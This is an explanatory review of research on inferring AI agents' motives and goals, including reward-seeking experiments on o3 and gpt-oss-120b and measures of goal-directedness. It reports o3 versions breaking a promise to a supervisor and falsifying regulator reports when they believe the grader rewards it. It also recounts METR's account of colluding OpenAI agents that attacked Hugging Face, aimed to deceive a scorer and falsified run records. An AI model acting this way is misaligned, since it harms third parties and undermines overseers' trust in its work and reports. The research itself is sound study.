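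In one example, the documents are about whether Python code should put text in single or double quotation marks, which makes no difference to how the code runs. One copy of a model reads that the grader prefers single quotes and OpenAI's leadership prefers double quotes, while another copy reads the reverse. Each copy reads about 9,200 documents, half about each party. The documents describe only what the parties prefer, not how AI models behave, so that the copies have no model behaviour to imitate.

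The two parties must want conflicting things for the experiment to separate motives. In early trials, Højmark and colleagues changed models' beliefs about what only one party wanted. Models often inferred that the others wanted the same thing, so a model that switched to single quotes might have been trying to please any of them.

If $r_1$ is the rate of single quotes when the grader prefers them and $r_2$ is the rate when the leadership does, the measure is

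$$\Delta = \ln\frac{r_1}{1-r_1} - \ln\frac{r_2}{1-r_2}$$

This is the logarithm of an odds ratio. It is positive if the model sides with the grader, negative if it sides with the leadership, and zero if the documents make no difference to its choice.

#### A check on models with known motives

Højmark and colleagues first tested the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They had trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three versions. On three other sets of tasks, it still did so for two versions, but the one trained to please users slightly favoured the grader.

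They think this version had not learned its motive well, partly because the original model already favoured the grader. That is plausible, since training had moved the model towards users. But it means a small positive score doesn't prove a model mainly serves the grader. Comparisons between versions of the same model are more reliable.

#### Results for o3

They then applied the method to four versions of o3, saved at different points during a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each version to cover three choices of coding style and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, invented EU laws. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

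On average, later versions sided more strongly with the grader against each of the other parties. Results for pairs without the grader changed comparatively little. If later versions had simply absorbed the documents better, those pairs should have changed more too. The trend was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

Another experiment used honesty instead of coding style. The agent had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but needed the tool to finish its task. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse.

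| Version of o3 | Broke its promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise: grader rewards honesty | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

When the agent believed that the grader rewarded finishing, the odds of breaking the promise were about 68 times as high for the late version and about twice as high for the early version. The late version had already broken its promise in most runs before reading any documents, and 87% was close to that original rate. The documents therefore changed its behaviour mainly by making it honest when it believed honesty would be rewarded. A second test, in which the agent could falsify reports to regulators, gave a similar pattern.

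The method also distinguished models that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests. For one choice of coding style, the average difference in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

These experiments show whose wishes a model follows when it believes those wishes conflict, but not why. A model may want the grader's approval for its own sake, or it may want approval so that its developers don't change some other goal it has. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking. The o3 results apply only to the versions tested, not to the one OpenAI released after safety training.

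### What OpenAI's agents were after

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research tried to establish why. About 1,200 agents that were meant to work separately had exchanged messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

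The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. Shortly after OpenAI disclosed the attack, The Decoder reported that the agents had wanted to steal solutions to the test.

METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the scoring worked. They had already found a way to produce the flags for their tasks, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also read the record of each run and reject flags obtained in the wrong way. Many were also very confident that their own task was impossible, so they had little reason to look for a genuine solution. They hoped that data from other runs of the test would show how the scorer judged them, and the attack grew out of a joint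 project to deceive the scorer.

This works like an unplanned experiment. An agent that only wanted the flags would have had no reason to continue once it could produce them, but these agents continued and looked for information about the scorer. Their messages and written reasoning also suggest that they wanted more than the flags. When they discussed altering the records of their own runs, they always said the purpose was to deceive the automated scorer, not people.

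It is less clear why individual agents joined. METR found that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but thought it would help the group's research and were generally inclined to help their peers. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. This looks like loyalty to the group, but agents recruiting for such experiments often chose peers with little budget left, which had less to lose. Agents may also have treated messages from other agents as instructions. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, but METR's agreement with OpenAI didn't cover whether this contributed.

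METR couldn't test these explanations by experiment because the investigators couldn't give new prompts to the internal OpenAI model that ran about 95% of the agents involved. They had to rely on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. An agent's stated reasons may not be the ones that determined its behaviour, as the funding email showed.

The records were also too long for three people to read in six days, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to agents run by GPT-5.6 Sol. The same model had run about 5% of the agents in the incident. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and METR warns that its summaries may have been too charitable. The investigators didn't catch it lying, but they couldn't rule out that it had. About 7% of the records contained entries that the agents had falsified, although all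 the cases the investigators found were small tests.

Researchers with access to the model could give one agent a passing score while the others were still stuck. If that agent had joined only to pass its own task, it should then stop taking part. If it continued, the researchers could remove the other agents' requests and see whether it still tried to help.

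## Does the agent have an objective at all, and can its internals show it?

A classifier trained on four motivations gives every agent one of the four labels, even an agent with no motivation. Inverse planning has the same flaw. In the corridor with a possible goal at each end, a lead of two steps toward one end makes the observer 98% sure that the agent's goal is there (with $\beta = 1$). An agent that chooses each step by coin toss has a lead of at least two after ten steps about 75% of the time, and the observer will then be almost certain of a goal the agent doesn't have.

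The observer can avoid this by adding "no goal" to the list of candidates. If the agent took six steps right and four left, that sequence is about ten times as likely to come from an agent tossing a coin as from one that wants the right-hand goal.

### Measuring goal-directedness from behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this comparison into a measure. An agent is goal-directed to the extent that a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, predicts its actions better than chance does. For an agent with $n$ possible actions at each step, the score is

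$$\max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \left(\ln \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \ln \tfrac{1}{n}\right)\right]$$

where $\pi_\beta$ is the softmax choice rule for that utility function, with whichever $\beta$ predicts best.

In the paper's example, a mouse can tell whether some cheese is to its left or right, and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting rule also assigns an 80% probability to moving towards the cheese. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is −0.50 under this rule and −0.69 under random guessing, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two moves. A score of 0.19 means that one move is weak evidence, but ten such moves are typically about seven times as likely under the rule as under random guessing.

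An observer who doesn't know the utility function can search a family of functions for the one with the highest score. If these functions can refer to the actions themselves, any agent that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score, because some function rewards whatever it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend functions of outcomes, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. Their measure also allows a negative $\beta$, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it.

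Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, trained a classifier to make the comparison. They generated 10,000 random environments with ten states and four actions each. For half, they computed an optimal policy for a random reward function, and for the other half they chose a policy at random. A policy's goal-directedness is $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the classifier's probability that the policy was optimised, so a policy with $p = 0.8$ scores 4. The most useful clue was that the optimised policies less often stayed in the same state.

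Xu and Rivera also fine-tuned copies of the language model Llama-2-7B on maths problems. Some copies learned from every token of a text and others from only one random token. A classifier could distinguish the two kinds by their activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes a text. It still worked on copies fine-tuned on a different set of problems. But it isn't clear that learning from fewer tokens makes a model more goal-directed, so the classifier may only have detected the training method.

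Neither paper separates motivation from skill. A mouse with a poor sense of smell would score low on the first measure even if it wanted nothing but cheese. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, corrected for this by comparing an agent with what it could achieve if it fully used its own abilities:

$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{best result within its abilities} - \text{random result}}$$

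In one of their tasks, a language model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, but its measurements of the blocks are noisy. A separate test, in which it only has to estimate one block's height, shows how well it can measure. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, and the model would reach 17.5 cm if it measured as well as in the separate test, but it reaches only 17 cm. Its score is (17 − 15)/(17.5 − 15) = 0.8. Most of the eight models they tested, all from early 2025 or before, fell short of full goal-directedness, often because they took too few measurements. A low score doesn't show whether the agent lacks a goal or has a different one, since an agent that cared only about finishing quickly would also skip measurements.

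In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of a different goal in models' errors. They ran models many times on the same task and split the error into bias, which is the same in every run, and variance, which changes from run to run. An agent that consistently pursues the wrong goal should show mostly bias. For a coding agent that passes a certain test with probability $p$, the average squared error is $1-p$, of which $p(1-p)$ is variance. The share due to variance is therefore $p$, the chance that a failed run would succeed if repeated.

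This share rose in all the leading models Hägele and colleagues tested (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini) the longer the models reasoned or acted. The researchers expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. High variance is evidence against the idea that one wrong goal explains the failures. High bias is harder to interpret, because an agent that lacks a skill or misreads its instructions will also fail in the same way each time.

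### A language model in a maze

Arghal and colleagues combined their maze tests of GPT-OSS-20B with an examination of the model's activations. They used 300 mazes, from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, with layouts ranging from no walls to a dense maze without loops. The share of the agent's moves that lay on a shortest path fell from 97.3% in the smallest mazes to 78.7% in the largest, and from 100% with no walls to 66.6% with the densest walls.

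They then reflected the mazes, rotated them by 90 degrees, exchanged rows with columns, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes significantly affected the agent's success or accuracy. They take this as evidence that the agent responds to the task and not to incidental features of the layout.

This test may miss a directional bias. If the original mazes have no preferred direction, an agent that is better at moving right than left would do better in some of the reflected mazes and worse in about as many others, so its average would not change. Comparing only mazes that have the goal on the right with their mirror images would reveal the bias.

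The agent was less consistent when a maze contained a key. If a locked door blocked the way, it always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the key was useless, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. But about half of random wrong moves would also go towards the key, since nearly every move in a grid brings the agent closer to a given square or further from it. When two equally short routes led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them, the agent picked it up in 67.3% of runs.

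The prompt may also have contributed, alongside a learned association between keys and doors. It explained at length how to fetch keys and open doors, even for mazes that had no door.

### What the probes recovered

A probe is a small classifier trained to read information from a model's activations. Arghal and colleagues recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began to reason, and again at the end of its reasoning, just before it chose a move. One probe took these activations and the coordinates of a square, and classified the square as agent, goal, wall, open floor, or padding, which marks positions outside a smaller maze. They applied this probe to every square to produce what they call a cognitive map. Other probes predicted the distance to the goal and the agent's next ten moves.

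| What the probe predicts | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of a square | 75% correct | 60% correct |
| Distance to the goal | Off by 3.2 steps on average | Off by 2.7 steps |
| Next move | 41.5% correct | 66.5% correct |

The maps were blurred, with the probe often labelling several neighbouring squares as the goal, but its best guess was less than two steps away on average, even in the largest mazes. A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, did much worse. On 11 × 11 mazes it classified 39.1% of squares correctly, compared with 75.7% for a more flexible probe. The model may store the map in a complicated form, or the flexible probe may be computing part of the map itself rather than reading it from the activations.

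The probe had to predict all ten moves at once, so it couldn't use its earlier predictions to guess the later ones. Before the model reasoned, the probe got the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing. After the model reasoned, the probe was better at predicting up to four moves but worse at predicting five or more. Arghal and colleagues think reasoning shifts the model's focus from the layout and the longer route to the next move.

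They varied the probe's size to check whether it was solving the mazes itself. If it were, a larger probe should have done better, but a four-layer probe did no better overall than a two-layer one. Guessing is still a low baseline. Routes often continue in a straight line, so a predictor that knew only the first move could repeat it and do far better than 0.1%.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a small network trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained probes that predicted from the network's activations where it would later step and push boxes. As a stricter control, they also trained probes on the board itself. These did much worse, so the probes on the activations were not simply computing the solution from the board. By editing the activations to represent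 a different plan, they could steer the network into carrying it out.

Arghal and colleagues had less success with editing the agent's activations. They copied activations from a run in which the agent or the goal was on a different square into the original run. Copying them at a single layer never changed the agent's move in 456 attempts. Copying them at all layers at once did change it, either at the tokens that describe the maze or at the token just before the answer. But replacing every layer's activations for the maze is close to giving the model a different maze, so this doesn't show where or how the model represents its goal.

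### A wrong belief or a different goal?

Behaviour often can't show whether an agent has a false belief or a different objective, but probes could help. Suppose an agent walks away from the exit. If a probe shows that the agent represents the exit as being in the corner it is heading for, it probably has a false belief about where the exit is. If the probe shows that the agent represents the exit in the right place, it may have an objective other than reaching the exit.

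Arghal and colleagues checked the agent's moves against its decoded maps. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the map. They attribute these mistakes to the agent's inaccurate picture of the maze. However, if the maps showed what the agent believed, its moves should fit them better than they fit the real maze. Only 82.5% of all moves were right on the maps, compared with about 87% in the real mazes. Some of the errors on the maps must therefore come from the probe rather than the agent. They point out that they reduced each blurred map to a single position for the agent and one for the goal, which discards the model's uncertainty.

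The probe's "goal" label can also mislead. It refers to the square called the goal in the prompt, so the probe recovers the agent's belief about where that square is. An agent that cared only about keys could represent that location just as accurately.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, added an estimate of what the agent wants. They ran GPT-OSS-20B 200 times through a single 9 × 9 maze with a key and a locked door. Probes estimated its beliefs about its position, the key and the door, and inverse reinforcement learning estimated from its moves how much it valued each state. The belief-action gap is the value that the agent's move $a$ loses compared with the best move given its beliefs:

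$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\left[g(s,a')\right] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\left[g(s,a)\right]$$

Here $q$ is the decoded belief about the current state, and $g(s,a)$ is the estimated value of the state that action $a$ leads to. Suppose the agent is 70% sure that the key is one step to its right and 30% sure that it is one step to its left. If reaching the key is worth 1 and anything else 0, going right is worth 0.7 and going left 0.3. If the agent goes left, the gap is 0.4, and neither its beliefs nor its values explain it.

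The average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it. The share of cases in which the probe placed the agent within one step of its true position also fell, from 95.5% to 60.8%. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning made the agent's moves more consistent with its beliefs without giving it a more accurate picture of its position.

The estimated values are too unreliable for a firm conclusion. In states not used for fitting, they predicted 29.2% of moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for guessing. The gap also tends to shrink when the values predict the agent's moves better, so some of its fall may come from the better fit.

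Okcu and colleagues also asked the model about the maze directly. In three cases where the agent had walked into a wall, the model correctly answered that the way was blocked. It looks as if the model had detected the wall and failed to use that information, but the question itself may have made it check.

They then interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and made it choose a move. Its preferred move typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. They also asked about six of its beliefs about the maze. Only 14 of the 682 changes in preferred move came with a change in whether any of these beliefs was correct, so the model usually changed its mind without correcting any of them, though it may have corrected beliefs they didn't ask about.

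#### Decoding is not control

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use for the decision in question. Similarly, *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) points out that information about future events may be present because it helps with the current prediction, not because the model is planning.

Okcu and colleagues tested this by changing the model's written reasoning and its activations. When they replaced the start of its reasoning with text from a different decision, the model gave the move chosen in that decision an average probability of 60% to 67%, and its original move 13% to 17%.

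Changing the activations had much less effect. A probe could predict fairly well from the last 12 tokens of reasoning how decided the model was. But pushing the activations at those tokens towards a chosen move produced that move in only 3.6% of cases, the same as pushing them in a random direction. Replacing the activations with those from another decision produced that decision's move in at most 20.8% of cases. Okcu and colleagues don't conclude that the model ignores this information, since other edits might work.

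To show that an internal state is a goal, researchers would have to change what it represents and find that the agent's behaviour changes to match, preferably in several situations. For example, changing the state from "key" to "exit" should make the agent leave keys alone in new mazes without changing its beliefs about where the keys are. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* also proposes interventions to distinguish systems that store goals from those that only appear to have them.

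### Can anyone list the goals?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, from behaviour or from internals. Both approaches assume that researchers can list possible goals and define each one precisely. But a mouse that runs to some cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger, and it may want to eat now or store the cheese for later. Each added condition produces another goal, and the same run fits many of them.

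They argue that looking inside the system doesn't remove the difficulty. Two systems can pursue the same goal through quite different mechanisms, so a probe that works on one may fail on the other. Part of the goal may also lie outside the system. For example, a mouse might look only for yellow things in a world where the yellow things are cheese. Its internal state would represent the colour, but an observer would say it was looking for cheese.

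They support this with an experiment in which they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks. They then trained other classifiers to identify a network's task from its weights, and these did no better than chance. Raw weights can therefore be a poor guide to what separately trained networks have learned. The result is less relevant to probes like those of Arghal and colleagues, which used the activations of a single model and recovered a good deal of information about the maze.

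The best reply, which Rajcic and Søgaard mention, is that goal attributions can be useful even if no description of a goal is uniquely correct. They accept this as long as researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only where those assumptions are reasonable. An observer rarely needs to choose between every possible version of a goal. For example, "the mouse wants cheese" and "the mouse wants cheddar" make the same predictions until the mouse finds some brie, and then the observer can see which predicts better. The observer still has to choose the candidate descriptions and the situations, but once these are fixed, which description predicts best is a factual question.

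The true goal may still be missing from the list. Comparing each candidate with chance offers some protection. If none predicts the agent's actions much better than guessing, the observer has a reason to report none of them instead of the least bad one. This comparison doesn't help when a listed goal produces the same actions as the missing one in every situation the observer has tried.

Rajcic and Søgaard would rather watch agents interact in realistic simulations and record features such as persistence without first defining goals. This could expose behaviour that nobody had thought to look for. They acknowledge that people may later use agents in ways the simulations didn't include.
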